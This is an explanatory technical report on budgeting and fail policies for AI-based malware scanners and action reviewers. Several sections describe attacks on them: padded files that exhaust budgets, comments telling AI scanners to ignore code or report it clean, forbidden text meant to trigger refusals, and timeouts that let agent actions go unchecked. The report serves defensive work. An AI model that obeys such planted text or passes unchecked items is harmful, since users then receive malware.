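If a scanner uses Claude Fable 5.2 and limits each model call to 100,000 input tokens and 25,000 output tokens, no call can cost more than $1.80. These limits stop a file from filling the million-token context window or driving the model to its maximum output. They don't limit the number of calls, so a scanning agent could still make 100 calls and spend up to $180.

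A limit on the analysis of the whole file prevents that. It should cover turns, tool calls, time and money, for example 20 turns, 40 tool calls, ten minutes and $3. An archive needs a single budget for everything inside it, because if each unpacked file had its own $3, an archive of 1,000 small scripts could cost $3,000. But an attacker can still upload 1,000 separate files that each cost just under $3 to analyze.

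A limit per submitter, say $30 a day, caps what one account can spend. The attacker can open more accounts, so new accounts may need lower limits. The operator also has to charge each scan to the right party. If a stranger opens a pull request and the scanner charges the project for it, the stranger can use up the project's budget and leave its developers without scans.

The limit on the whole service might be $2,000 a day and 50 scans at a time. This caps the bill, but it can turn denial of wallet into denial of service. 67 accounts spending $30 each would use up the day's budget, and nobody else could get a scan until the next day. An operator can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for established submitters.

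(These amounts only illustrate how the levels fit together. The right sizes depend partly on how much damage a missed file would do.)

Budgets can also fail when scans run in parallel. If 50 scans all check the total just before the money runs out, all 50 may run and together overspend by up to $150. To prevent this, the software can deduct each scan's maximum cost before the scan starts and refund whatever isn't used.

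### Why an output cap isn't enough

An output cap doesn't limit the number of tool calls or the time a scan takes. A tool call may need only 30 tokens, so even a 25,000-token cap on the whole scan's output would allow more than 800 calls. The cap also doesn't count the history that the model rereads before each turn. An agent that writes only 500 tokens a turn stays far below any sensible cap, but a hundred such turns cost $134.80 in the earlier example without caching.

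A 30-token request can also start a sandbox run that lasts four minutes. Ten of these in a row would take 40 minutes and use 300 output tokens. Waiting for the provider to respond to model calls may add more time without producing any tokens.

A time limit doesn't replace the other limits either. Reading a 750,000-token file with Fable 5.2 costs $6.00 no matter how fast the provider processes it, and an agent that makes calls in parallel can spend a lot in a minute.

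### A scan in stages

A scanner can keep most of its budget for difficult files by running cheap steps first. But each step saves money by leaving something out, and attackers can hide malware in what it leaves out.

The scanner first checks the size of the upload, then unpacks it with limits on total output, number of files, nesting depth, time, memory and disk space. It has to count the bytes as it unpacks them, because the sizes declared in an archive can be false. The main risk is that some legitimate software exceeds the limits. Attackers can also exceed them on purpose to avoid being scanned, if the operator lets oversized files through.

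**Duplicates and known libraries.** If the scanner has already judged an identical file, it can reuse the verdict. It can also remove exact copies of published libraries, which made up much of the text in the large malicious scripts Cloudflare studied. But build tools often rewrite libraries when they bundle them, so exact matching misses many copies. Approximate matching finds more of them, but an attacker could hide malicious code by changing one line of a popular library, so the scanner should keep every line that differs from the published version. It should also tell the model which library it removed, because a harmless remote-control library may be important evidence in a program presented as a calculator.

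At Fable 5.2's input price, the preprocessing that Wyss and colleagues used, which also stripped comments, would lower the average cost of reading an updated package from $4.37 to $0.20. Preprocessing needs its own time limit because theirs occasionally took more than an hour.

**Comments.** Stripping comments would have removed most of the padding from a file like the npm package that repeated a chatbot cliché. It would also remove evidence, since a comment telling AI scanners to ignore a file is a good reason to look at it more closely. The scanner can search comments for such text before deleting them. More seriously, some programs can read their own source code, so a comment may contain data that the program later decodes and runs. The stripping tool may also parse the end of a comment differently from the real interpreter and delete code that would have run. As a precaution, the scanner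 can keep the original and let the model look up what the tool removed.

**Deterministic checks.** Conventional detection rules come next, preferably run in a matcher that can't backtrack. If a file matches known malware, the scanner can reach a verdict without a model. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, because new malware may not match any rule. An operator that sends only matching files to the model, as Nextron Systems does, saves most of the cost but depends on its rules to detect new malware.

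A cheap model then reads what is left and gives a brief answer. With Claude Haiku 5.5, this costs about 0.2 cents for the 10 kB script, even with 3,000 reasoning tokens. The model may miss subtle malware, and if the scan ends there, nobody will find out. An operator can estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of the cleared files for full analysis.

**Escalation.** A stronger model analyzes the files that still look suspicious. If 4% of ordinary scripts go on from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the average cost is

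$0.002 + 0.04 × $0.156 = $0.008

This is about a nineteenth of the cost of sending every script to Fable 5.2. But an attacker can make a harmless file look suspicious. If a crafted script always reaches Fable 5.2 and uses up a 25,000-token output cap, it costs about $1.03, or roughly 125 times the average. Without the cheap first pass, the ratio would be 6.6. Staged scanning therefore makes each attack cost the operator slightly more in dollars and much more relative to normal use. An operator that sets its budget by its normal bill could run out of money quickly, so it makes sense to limit escalations per submitter.

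**The verdict.** The scanner has to stop investigating while it can still afford an answer. For a scanning agent, the software can allow another turn only if

money spent + maximum cost of the next turn + cost of the verdict ≤ budget

Suppose the budget is $3, the history has reached 50,000 tokens, and each turn may write up to 4,000 more. The next turn costs at most $0.56, and a final call that reads the history and writes a verdict costs about $0.50. The agent should stop investigating once it has spent $1.94.

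An operator that runs its own model can also insert the marker that ends the reasoning and starts the answer. This doesn't always work, because the model may continue to reason inside the answer. *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, by Zhang and colleagues, mentions a recent method that tries to suppress this by adjusting the model's attention. A verdict may also be less reliable when the analysis is cut short.

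### Limits for agents that call tools

*Persistent Billable State* gives concrete limits for a tool-calling agent. The software checks them before each new model call, so no cooperation from the model is necessary. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested three sets:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
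| Growth of the input in one turn | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The three sets of limits also capped tool calls per turn and growth relative to the size of the first input. All three sets stopped every recorded attack, usually through the growth limit. Without that limit, five of the six types of attack ran two to four turns longer and used 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them.

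In another test, the moderate limits also stopped all 60 long legitimate tasks at the sixth turn, because the tasks took 8 to 12 steps and the limits allowed only five consecutive turns with tool calls. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues applied the turn limit only if the history was growing suspiciously, it stopped none of them, but the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven.

A scanner can't use these limits unchanged. With Fable 5.2, an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 3,000 per turn would spend $0.16 on its first input, which is more than the moderate limit. Without caching, it would exceed the relaxed limit on its third turn.

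The spending limit also took effect only after the agent had exceeded it. The overshoot was small in these tests, at most half a cent with all the limits active. It could be much larger with an expensive model and a long history, which is a reason to check each turn's maximum cost in advance.

### Detecting repetition and RADAR

A detector can sometimes end a stuck scan long before it reaches a limit. Checking tool calls for repetition and progress saves money in easy cases, but attackers can evade these checks, so they can't replace a budget.

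Within a single model call, software can look for repeated text or forbid it. RADAR, the method in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, instead monitors and adjusts the model's attention. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two other defenses on a small version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Defense | Attack inputs that caused a loop | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
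| AUSteer, which adjusts other internal signals | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Blocking repeated three-token sequences | 0.0% | 58.4% |

Blocking repetition ended every loop but lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. It would probably work even less well for a scanner, because code is full of short sequences that a model may need to quote more than once. It also doesn't guarantee a shorter answer, since the model may still ramble until it reaches the output cap.

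Across five models, RADAR cut the loop rate from 34.4% to 12.8% for an attack designed to cause repetition, but only from 60.8% to 52.8% for problems with a missing premise. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 67.5% to 71.5% on average. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on only 125 questions, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens or how much money RADAR saved.

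RADAR might save more tokens as an alarm. In successful missing-premise attacks, its confidence score for a problem passed 50% after an average of 450 tokens, almost 4,000 tokens before the text began to repeat. But at that threshold, its final classification of the reasoning as harmful or not was correct in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. Ending every flagged scan would therefore stop some useful analyses. A gentler response would be to reduce the scan's remaining budget or ask for a verdict.

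RADAR needs access to the model's attention, so a scanner that rents a closed model can't use it. It also checks the reasoning only when the total length of input and output reaches a power of two, which is too infrequent for a scanner. With a 40,000-token file, the first check would come at 65,536 tokens, after the model had written more than 25,000.

### Separate queues and PD3F

A budget limits the resources a crafted file can use, but the file can still delay other scans before it reaches the limit. Suppose ten Fable 5.2 calls can run at once. An ordinary scan takes 34 seconds, so the service can complete about 18 a minute. A crafted file that reaches a 25,000-token output cap takes 255 seconds. If one file in ten is crafted and all files share a queue, the service completes fewer than 10 legitimate scans a minute.

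The operator could instead give eight of the ten slots to a fast queue with a cap of 6,000 tokens. Files that hit the cap restart in a slow queue, which has the other two slots. At full load, the fast queue completes about 12 legitimate scans a minute. The slow queue receives more than one crafted file a minute but finishes only about one every two minutes, so it keeps growing and delays legitimate files that need a long analysis.

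Giving each submitter a separate queue can keep one submitter's backlog from delaying everyone else. In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version that also gives each user a reputation score. Their system compares each request's running time, hardware use and output length with those of ordinary requests, and checks whether the overall pattern looks ordinary. Heavy, unusual requests lower a user's score, and users with high scores go first.

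The score also determines when the system starts pushing the model to finish:

length limit = L_min + (score / starting score) × (L_max − L_min)

L_max is the maximum output length, and L_min is normally twice the average length of an ordinary response. If the average is 500 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user with half the starting score gets 1,000 + 0.5 × 3,096 = 2,548 tokens. After that, the system makes the stopping token more likely, especially if the text is repetitive.

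The tests used six open models without a separate reasoning stage. Ten ordinary users sent five requests each, and the throughput figures imply another ten attack requests. The server handled one request at a time. In most tests, PD3F completed more than four times as many legitimate requests per minute as a first-come, first-served queue, and it cut total processing time nearly in half. When Zhang and colleagues turned off PD3F's length control for Llama 3.1 70B, one attack kept the server busy for almost 19 hours instead of about five.

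Without an attack, the effect on processing time varied:

| Model | First come, first served | PD3F | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 413 s | 351 s | −15% |
| Llama 70B | 4,750 s | 7,916 s | +67% |
| Mistral 7B | 441 s | 465 s | +5% |
| Qwen 7B | 532 s | 483 s | −9% |
| Qwen 14B | 870 s | 721 s | −17% |
| Qwen 72B | 3,815 s | 3,070 s | −20% |

Zhang and colleagues describe PD3F's normal performance as comparable, but that doesn't fit the result for Llama 70B. They also measured accuracy for three of the smaller models on three sets of 100 questions. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 72% for one model and fell by four points for each of the other two. There were too few questions to rule out a small loss in accuracy.

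PD3F may work less well for a security scanner. Each new account starts with the full score and gets the maximum output length, so an attacker can avoid the limits by repeatedly opening accounts. A legitimate developer who submits complicated packages could get a bad score. The length control also requires access to the stopping token's probability as the model generates text, though an operator can use the queues with any model.

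### Deadlines and cancellation

Suppose a scanner has five minutes to analyze a file and reserves the last 30 seconds for the verdict. If an agent starts a sandbox run after 200 seconds, the sandbox should get at most 70 seconds, even if its usual limit is four minutes. The agent has to pass the deadline on to every tool, and each tool has to pass it on to any program it starts. If every tool used its own four-minute limit instead, five calls in a row could take 20 minutes.

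The operator also has to decide when the time limit starts. If the five-minute limit includes time in the queue, an attacker who fills the queue can make other people's scans expire before they begin. If it doesn't, each scan gets its full time but may start very late. Separate limits for waiting and scanning make it easier to see which problem has occurred.

When time runs out, the scanner has to stop the work as well as stop waiting for it. Closing a connection doesn't necessarily make the provider stop generating tokens or charging for them. ClamAV's background service had a similar problem with zip bombs. A scanner should use the provider's cancellation function if there is one, kill the sandbox and every process it started, and delete the temporary files. An operator can test whether cancellation works by canceling some long calls and comparing the provider's usage records with the tokens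 received before cancellation.

Automatic retries can defeat all of these limits. If the software retries twice after a timeout, a file that always causes a timeout triggers three calls. Retries should count against the original call's budget and share its deadline.

### Published guidance and providers' controls

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, includes these attacks in its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Its entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts, limits on queued actions, and monitoring for unusual resource use. It also recommends "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load. This is harder for a scanner than for a chatbot, because a less thorough scan may miss malware.

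The 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now focuses on attackers who trigger expensive computation at little cost to themselves, and it warns that limiting the number of requests is not enough. It recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that automatically cut off agents. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that these cutoffs should limit loops, recursion depth and the number of operations that one request can start. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* also suggests human approval for expensive actions. That could work for a few very large scans, but an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers with requests.

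MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists denial of service and "cost harvesting" as separate techniques. The countermeasures it lists include limiting how many queries a user can send in a given period and timing out queries that use excessive resources.

Few developers of agent tools seem to have built in such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Only 17 had any of the safeguards the researchers looked for, and only one limited cost. These counts may understate how common limits are, since operators can also set them in the software that runs the agent. The maintainers of one of the standard's main software kits told the researchers that such limits belonged there.

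Model providers' usual controls apply to single calls or whole accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers cap the output of a call, and both limit requests and tokens per minute. Providers may also offer monthly spending limits or alerts, but an alert doesn't stop a call. If a provider allows separate limits for different projects, an operator can put anonymous uploads in one project and its own company's code in another, so that strangers can't use up the whole allowance. The operator's own software usually has to enforce limits on a single file or submitter, because the provider receives all the calls from one customer and generally can't tell whose file each call is about.

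## What an unfinished scan should count as

Even with a generous scan budget, some scans will be unfinished, meaning that they end without a valid verdict because of a limit, an error or a refusal. When this happens, a fail-open scanner allows the package to go online or the agent's action to go ahead, while a fail-closed scanner blocks it.

Ordinary products differ on whether to allow something they haven't finished checking. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan* explains that the company's storage system releases files above a size limit without scanning them, even if the administrator has made scanning mandatory. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a reviewer model that can approve risky actions in place of the user. According to *Add guardian approval MVP*, a note on an early version of its code, the reviewer blocks the action if it times out, fails to start, returns malformed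 output or hits any other error.

### The argument that every timeout helps the attacker

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, argue that an attacker wins under any fixed timeout policy. They studied safety checkers that judge each action an AI agent proposes before the agent takes it, but the argument would apply to other AI security scanners too:

1. For any budget, some input exceeds it.
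2. When a scan exceeds its budget, the scanner must either allow or block the item.
3. Allowing the item lets unchecked material through.
4. Blocking the item denies service to legitimate users.

One experiment tested two timeout policies on an agent doing ten tasks on a small shopping site, such as searching for products and checking out. The checker had 30 seconds to judge each action.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Time per step | Timeouts |
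|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 5 |
| Attack, timeouts allow the action | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 17 |
| Attack, timeouts block the action | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the completion rates are weak evidence. If the policy made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between six and three would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues suggest that allowing actions after a timeout helped the agent because the attack also made the checker block legitimate actions. That could explain why the agent, when under attack, completed more tasks with the time limit than without it. It doesn't explain why the agent also completed more than it did without an attack, but that difference is a single task.

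The agent lost 34 of its 55 actions when timeouts blocked actions. When timeouts allowed actions instead, 17 went ahead unchecked, including 10 in the 11-step checkout task, where the agent entered payment details and submitted the order. The missing checks did no harm in this test because the user had asked for a purchase, but they could have if the site had also tricked the agent into buying something else.

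Blocking also led to twice as many timeouts as allowing, probably because a blocked agent tries something else, and each new attempt needs another check. The average step took almost twice the 30-second limit, so the software may also have retried some checks or kept waiting after the limit.

### What a timeout says about the file

Whatever a scanner's analysis budget, some input will exceed it. But getting malware past the scanner is harder than making it time out, because the scanner can call a file malicious as soon as it finds code that steals passwords, but has to examine the whole file before calling it harmless. The attacker therefore has to use up the budget before the scanner finds anything malicious.

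This helps only if the scanner keeps what it has found. According to *clamscan*, the manual for ClamAV's command-line antivirus scanner, a match with a known virus normally ends the scan immediately, so later parts of the file can't use up the budget and hide the match. A scanning agent can do something similar by recording each suspicious finding outside the model's context. If the agent then runs out of money, the software can still block the file based on those findings.

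A timeout by itself is poor evidence that a file is malicious. RogueOne, the conventional program in Wyss and colleagues' comparison, ended in a timeout or another error on 8% of ordinary updates. Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious and malicious updates always cause a timeout. About 81 of every 1,000 scans would then be unfinished, 80 of them scans of ordinary updates. An AI security scanner might fail much less often, but even if it failed on only 1% of ordinary updates, the unfinished scans would include about ten ordinary updates for every malicious one.

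Codex distinguishes timeouts from denials. When its reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. When the reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that this alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). An operator can likewise block a package whose scan didn't finish without accusing its author of distributing malware.

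### Alternatives to allowing or blocking

A scanner can also hold an item, try a different analyzer or ask a person, so the weakest step in the argument is the assumption that it must allow or block the item. ESET recommends that missing output from a model trigger further checks, and that no single model have sole authority to declare code safe.

A different analyzer helps most if it fails for different reasons. A second language model may well get stuck on the same difficult code, whereas conventional detection rules will finish in a predictable time if the matcher can't backtrack. A sandbox can run a program without first working out what its code does, although a stalling loop may delay the result. If these tools find something malicious, the operator has a reason to block the file. Otherwise, the software shouldn't change "unfinished" to "harmless", because the file still hasn't had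 the analysis the operator wanted.

People can review only a small number of unfinished scans. Nextron Systems' model runs 4,618 scans a day. If 2% of them didn't finish and a person had to check each of those packages, reviewers would get about 92 cases a day on top of their usual 100, and an attacker could add more.

For agents, asking a person is even harder. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The agent could take 9,280 of them inside its sandbox without review. The reviewer model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. If every review failed and the software asked the user instead, the user would get 720 requests rather than three.

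Users wouldn't check all of those requests carefully. Trębacz and colleagues report that people approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing. Some turn off all restrictions, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had approved every command that starts with "python". A fail-closed policy that interrupts people too often can therefore let more through.

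Agents also need a limit on repeated blocking. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Such a limit would have helped in the shopping experiment, where the agent kept running into timeouts. But if the software counted timeouts as denials, a web page that stalled three checks in a row could stop the agent's work. That would still be denial of service, though it would waste less money and the user would find out sooner.

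Holding an item only postpones the decision, and the attacker can fill the queue of held items too, so the operator needs a rule for items that nobody reviews. A package registry could reject a new version that has been held for a week and let its author submit a simpler one. The attacker would still cause some delay and use up some of the scanner's budget, but the malware would not be published.

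### Who loses when a scanner blocks

Blocking a file often denies service mainly to the attacker. If a malicious package exhausts the scanner and the registry doesn't publish it, the attacker has wasted an upload. The operator has used computing resources on the scan, but other users lose nothing as long as their scans run separately.

If attackers use a stolen account, the legitimate maintainer may also suffer. In June 2026, attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of widely used bioinformatics packages on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. If a registry blocks only the new version, users can keep installing the previous one. If it blocks the whole package or suspends the account, attackers can use the scanner to take legitimate software offline.

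Hostile text in a shared repository can hurt many more people. If the scanner reads the whole repository for every proposed change, one test file that exhausts it causes a fail-closed policy to block every change, including urgent security fixes. Scanning only the changed lines avoids this, because only the pull request that adds the file fails.

If the scanner needs the whole repository for context, it can give each file a share of the total budget. When one file uses up its share, the scanner can still check the others, and only changes that affect the unfinished file have to wait. Changes that depend on that file may also be delayed, but this is much better than blocking the whole project.

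A scan can also expire in the queue because an attacker has overloaded the service. The package's author shouldn't lose the upload for that reason, and a second scan will probably succeed once the load drops. The software should therefore record why each scan ended, so that it can retry scans that expired during an overload and send files that used up their own budget to a different analyzer. Running the same scan again on those files would probably just use up the budget again.

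### How long the decision can wait

A package registry can usually hold a new version for a few hours without serious problems. The attackers in the June campaign published six malicious versions in under a minute, according to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026). Endor Labs quarantined all six within 30 minutes. A one-hour hold would have been long enough in that case, even if another company's scanner had timed out, provided Endor Labs' finding was shared with that company. Other malware takes longer to detect, so an hour may not always be enough.

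Users can add their own delay. Socket reports that RubyGems and Bundler, the package installers for the Ruby programming language, introduced an optional cooldown for newly published packages in version 4.0.13. A cooldown gives researchers time to find malware before most people install it. It also delays security fixes, so someone must be able to make exceptions.

An agent can't wait an hour before each click. In the shopping experiment, a check normally took about a second, and even 30-second delays would make the agent much less useful. If a check doesn't finish, the software can instead limit what the unchecked action can do. For example, it could run a command in a sandbox without network access, so the command can't send out stolen data. For many commands, that would be enough for the agent to continue its task.

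This doesn't work for payments, messages to other people or deletions outside the sandbox. These can be hard to reverse, so it makes sense to block them and ask the user. If the agent is running overnight, nobody may be available to answer and the task will stop, but that is usually better than letting an unchecked payment through.

### Refusals and missing answers

When a model refuses to analyze a file, the operator has to decide how to treat that file, just as after a timeout. In the June campaign on PyPI that researchers call Hades, the main script began with text about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make a language model refuse to analyze it. The packages stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages, then 23 more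 package versions.

StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects software build systems, describes the text differently, as an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as clean. An analysis quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, mentions both fake instructions and forbidden content, so the attackers may have been trying to get either a false verdict or a refusal. A scanner that handles refusals correctly could still accept the false verdict.

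ESET calls the refusal technique GuardBreaker. The script used against a target in Ukraine came from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads more malware. The comment meant to trigger a refusal suggests the group expected the target to use an AI security scanner, but it doesn't show that a scanner refused.

There is better evidence that refusals can happen. Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, describes tests in which JFrog gave several models a similar file from the same family of worms. The tests used chatbots, the models' programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local computer. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local version of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the malware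 and the text aimed at the scanner.

In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The malware would get through if the scanner's software treated that refusal as a clean result. JFrog tested models rather than complete scanners, so the results don't show how many scanners have this flaw. Providers may also have changed their filters since.

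Software can easily approve a file by mistake when the scan never finished. For example, if it approves every file unless the model's answer contains the word "malicious", it would approve a file when the model refuses to answer, or when the model reaches its output cap while still reasoning and returns an empty answer. Malformed verdicts, which Cloudflare's researchers sometimes got from heavily padded scripts, could have the same effect. A safer program marks each scan as unfinished at the start and changes that status only when it receives a valid verdict.

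After a refusal, the scanner can try a model from another provider, which would have worked in JFrog's tests. The refused call wastes relatively little computation because it is short. Cohen also recommends static analysis, a sandbox or a human reviewer, and points out several warning signs in the file that could be detected without a model. For example, the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code to other tools, yet it ran a program during installation.

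A scanner could go further and block every file that causes a refusal. That would stop the malware in these cases, but legitimate files can cause refusals too. A bioinformatics package may discuss dangerous viruses, and a test suite for a safety filter has to contain text the filter should catch. Text that addresses the scanner directly is stronger evidence of bad intent than a refusal.

### How antivirus engines report exceeded limits

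Antivirus engines had scanning limits long before AI security scanners, and they report unfinished scans in different ways. By default, ClamAV scans at most 100 MB of a single file and 400 MB in total, including the contents of archives. It also stops after 17 levels of nesting, 10,000 files or two minutes. When a file exceeds the size limits, ClamAV stops scanning and marks it "OK", the same result it gives a file it has scanned completely and found clean.

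An administrator can make ClamAV report "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded FOUND" instead. This option is off by default, according to *clamd.conf*, the manual for the settings of ClamAV's background service. Turning it on avoids the false "OK", but ClamAV also uses "FOUND" for viruses. The manual warns that the message doesn't mean the file is infected and that other software has to handle this correctly. A mail server that deletes everything marked "FOUND" will also delete large legitimate attachments.

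The message may also leave out part of the reason a scan didn't finish. In *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV*, a user's scan had apparently run out of time but produced only an alert about size, and the summary counted the file as infected. Snyder, a ClamAV developer, replied that a scan can exceed several limits but ClamAV normally reports only one.

VirusTotal keeps unfinished scans separate from scans that find nothing malicious. Its *Reports* lists "Undetected" when an engine doesn't consider a file malicious, "Timeout" when the engine runs out of time and "Unable to process file type" when it can't read the file. VirusTotal records no verdict in the last two cases. Gatewatcher's *Malcore engine results* lists separate codes for an archive that takes too long and a scan that the user cancels in Malcore, a scanner that combines several antivirus engines.

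| Product | Result when a file exceeds a limit | Can other software tell it from a clean file? |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, default settings | "OK" | No |
| ClamAV, limit alerts on | "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded FOUND" | Yes, but it may mistake the file for a virus |
| VirusTotal | "Timeout", with no verdict | Yes |
| Malcore | "Exceeded Archive Timeout" | Yes |

A separate result for unfinished scans helps only if other software uses it. Suppose 70 engines check a file on VirusTotal and none flags it as malicious. All 70 may have finished, or 30 may have finished and 40 timed out. A program that reads only the number of "malicious" verdicts would get zero in both cases. VirusTotal's *Alerts AnalysisStats* provides separate counts for timeouts and other failures, so the program could instead require a minimum number of completed scans.

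VirusTotal also has a "confirmed timeout" count for engines that keep timing out after several retries and rescans. An AI security scanner could store a similar status. If it saved an unfinished scan as "harmless", the file could be permanently approved after a single timeout. If it saved nothing, an attacker could upload the same file repeatedly and make the operator pay for a full scan each time. The scanner can avoid both problems by saving the result as unfinished, along with the reason and the budget it used, and rescanning the file only with a larger budget or a different analyzer.

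## What thorough scanning costs when attackers choose the files

A larger budget per file lets a scanner finish more of its scans and find more malware in the files it reads. But each hostile file can then use up more money, so an operator with a fixed daily budget may have to leave other files unscanned. The same trade-off exists within a single program. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The History Is the Detector* that analyzing one region deeply uses up budget that could have covered more code.

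### Coverage and detection

If malware is as likely to be scanned as any other file, then

total detection = share of files scanned × chance of detecting malware at that budget

Suppose a service can spend $1,500 a day on deep scans and caps how much it spends on each file. Each day it receives 2,000 ordinary files that cost $0.50 each to scan, and 1,000 hostile files that contain no malware but always use up the cap. It scans files in random order until the money runs out. With a $5 cap, scanning everything would cost $6,000, so the service gets through 25% of the files. With a $1 cap, scanning everything would cost $2,000, so it gets through 75%.

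Suppose also that a few of the ordinary-looking files are real malware, too few to change the cost noticeably. The scanner can recognize 80% of this malware for $1 or less, and another 15% for between $1 and $5. It never recognizes the last 5%.

| Cap | Files scanned | Easier malware found | Harder malware found | All malware found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| $5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |

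With the $1 cap, the scanner finds more than twice as much malware overall, but none of the harder 15%. The harder malware might be hidden under several layers of encoding, or spread so widely across an update that only a long analysis can connect the pieces. If the scanner reports that it didn't finish analyzing such a file, the operator can still hold it. The bigger danger is that the scanner analyzes the file only superficially and marks it harmless.

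An attacker who learns the cap can also write malware that costs $2 to recognize. A scanner with a $1 cap would never catch it, and one with a $5 cap would catch it a quarter of the time. The scanner with the lower cap finds more malware in total only if it can recognize at least a third of what the other can.

Without the hostile files, scanning everything would cost about $1,000 with either cap. An operator who tested the $5 cap on normal traffic would therefore see no reason to lower it.

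The random order also matters because if the service took files in order of arrival, an attacker could upload 300 hostile files just after midnight, use up the whole $1,500 budget at the $5 cap per file, and then upload malware.

Quotas per submitter can help much more than a lower cap, provided the attacker has few accounts. Suppose the ordinary files come from 1,000 accounts and the hostile ones from 20. With a quota of $5 per account per day, the hostile files can use at most $100 a day. The service can scan all the ordinary files with the $5 cap and find about 95% of the malware. Its budget covers up to 100 hostile accounts before it has to leave files unscanned. If the attacker uploads each hostile file from a different account, the quota has no effect and coverage falls back to 25%.

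### Registry volumes and measured costs

Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate that npm receives 674,300 package updates a month, or about 22,500 a day. They counted 1,117,856 updates between late October 2024 and mid-January 2025, or about 13,000 a day. Today's volume may well be higher.

Reading a whole package with GPT-4 Turbo, the most expensive model tested, cost $5.46 on average. At 22,500 updates a day, that would come to about $123,000 daily. Reading only the reduced updates cost $0.25 each, or about $5,600 a day.

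All three models flagged all 209 malicious samples, although 163 seem to come from a single campaign and behave much alike. The most accurate model, GPT-4o, wrongly flagged 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates. Even this low rate would produce about 90 false alarms a day across the whole registry.

Newer models are much cheaper. Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), in *CASHEWS*, tested three inexpensive ones on 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages, half of them malicious. They compared a single call per file with a three-stage process, in which the model writes an assessment, criticizes it and then selects the best report. The table shows the cost of scanning the whole collection and the share of malicious files that each method missed:

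| Model | One call: cost | One call: missed | Three stages: cost | Three stages: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $3.34 | 7.2% | $57.67 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $8.73 | 7.3% | $100.66 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $6.62 | 11.5% | $31.65 | 10.6% |

A single call cost less than a fifth of a cent per file. The three-stage process cost 5 to 17 times as much and missed more malware with two of the three models. Its designers built it for older, weaker models, so these results show that extra spending can be useless, but not that it always is.

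Large files were harder to scan. Among the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, a single call missed about 35% of the malicious ones, partly because Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted a file as "harmless" when the scanner couldn't analyze it, which happened with about 30% of the large files.

The CASHEWS preprocessor decodes hidden text, removes code that seems irrelevant and shortens long strings. If a file is still too large, the scanner reads the three most suspicious pieces separately. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised coverage of the large files from 70% to 100% and cut the share of malware missed from 34.9% to 19.3%. The cost of the model calls rose from $6.26 to $12.07. Paying for coverage worked better in this test than paying for second opinions, since the three-stage process without CASHEWS cost $50.37 on the same files and still missed 28.3% of the malware.

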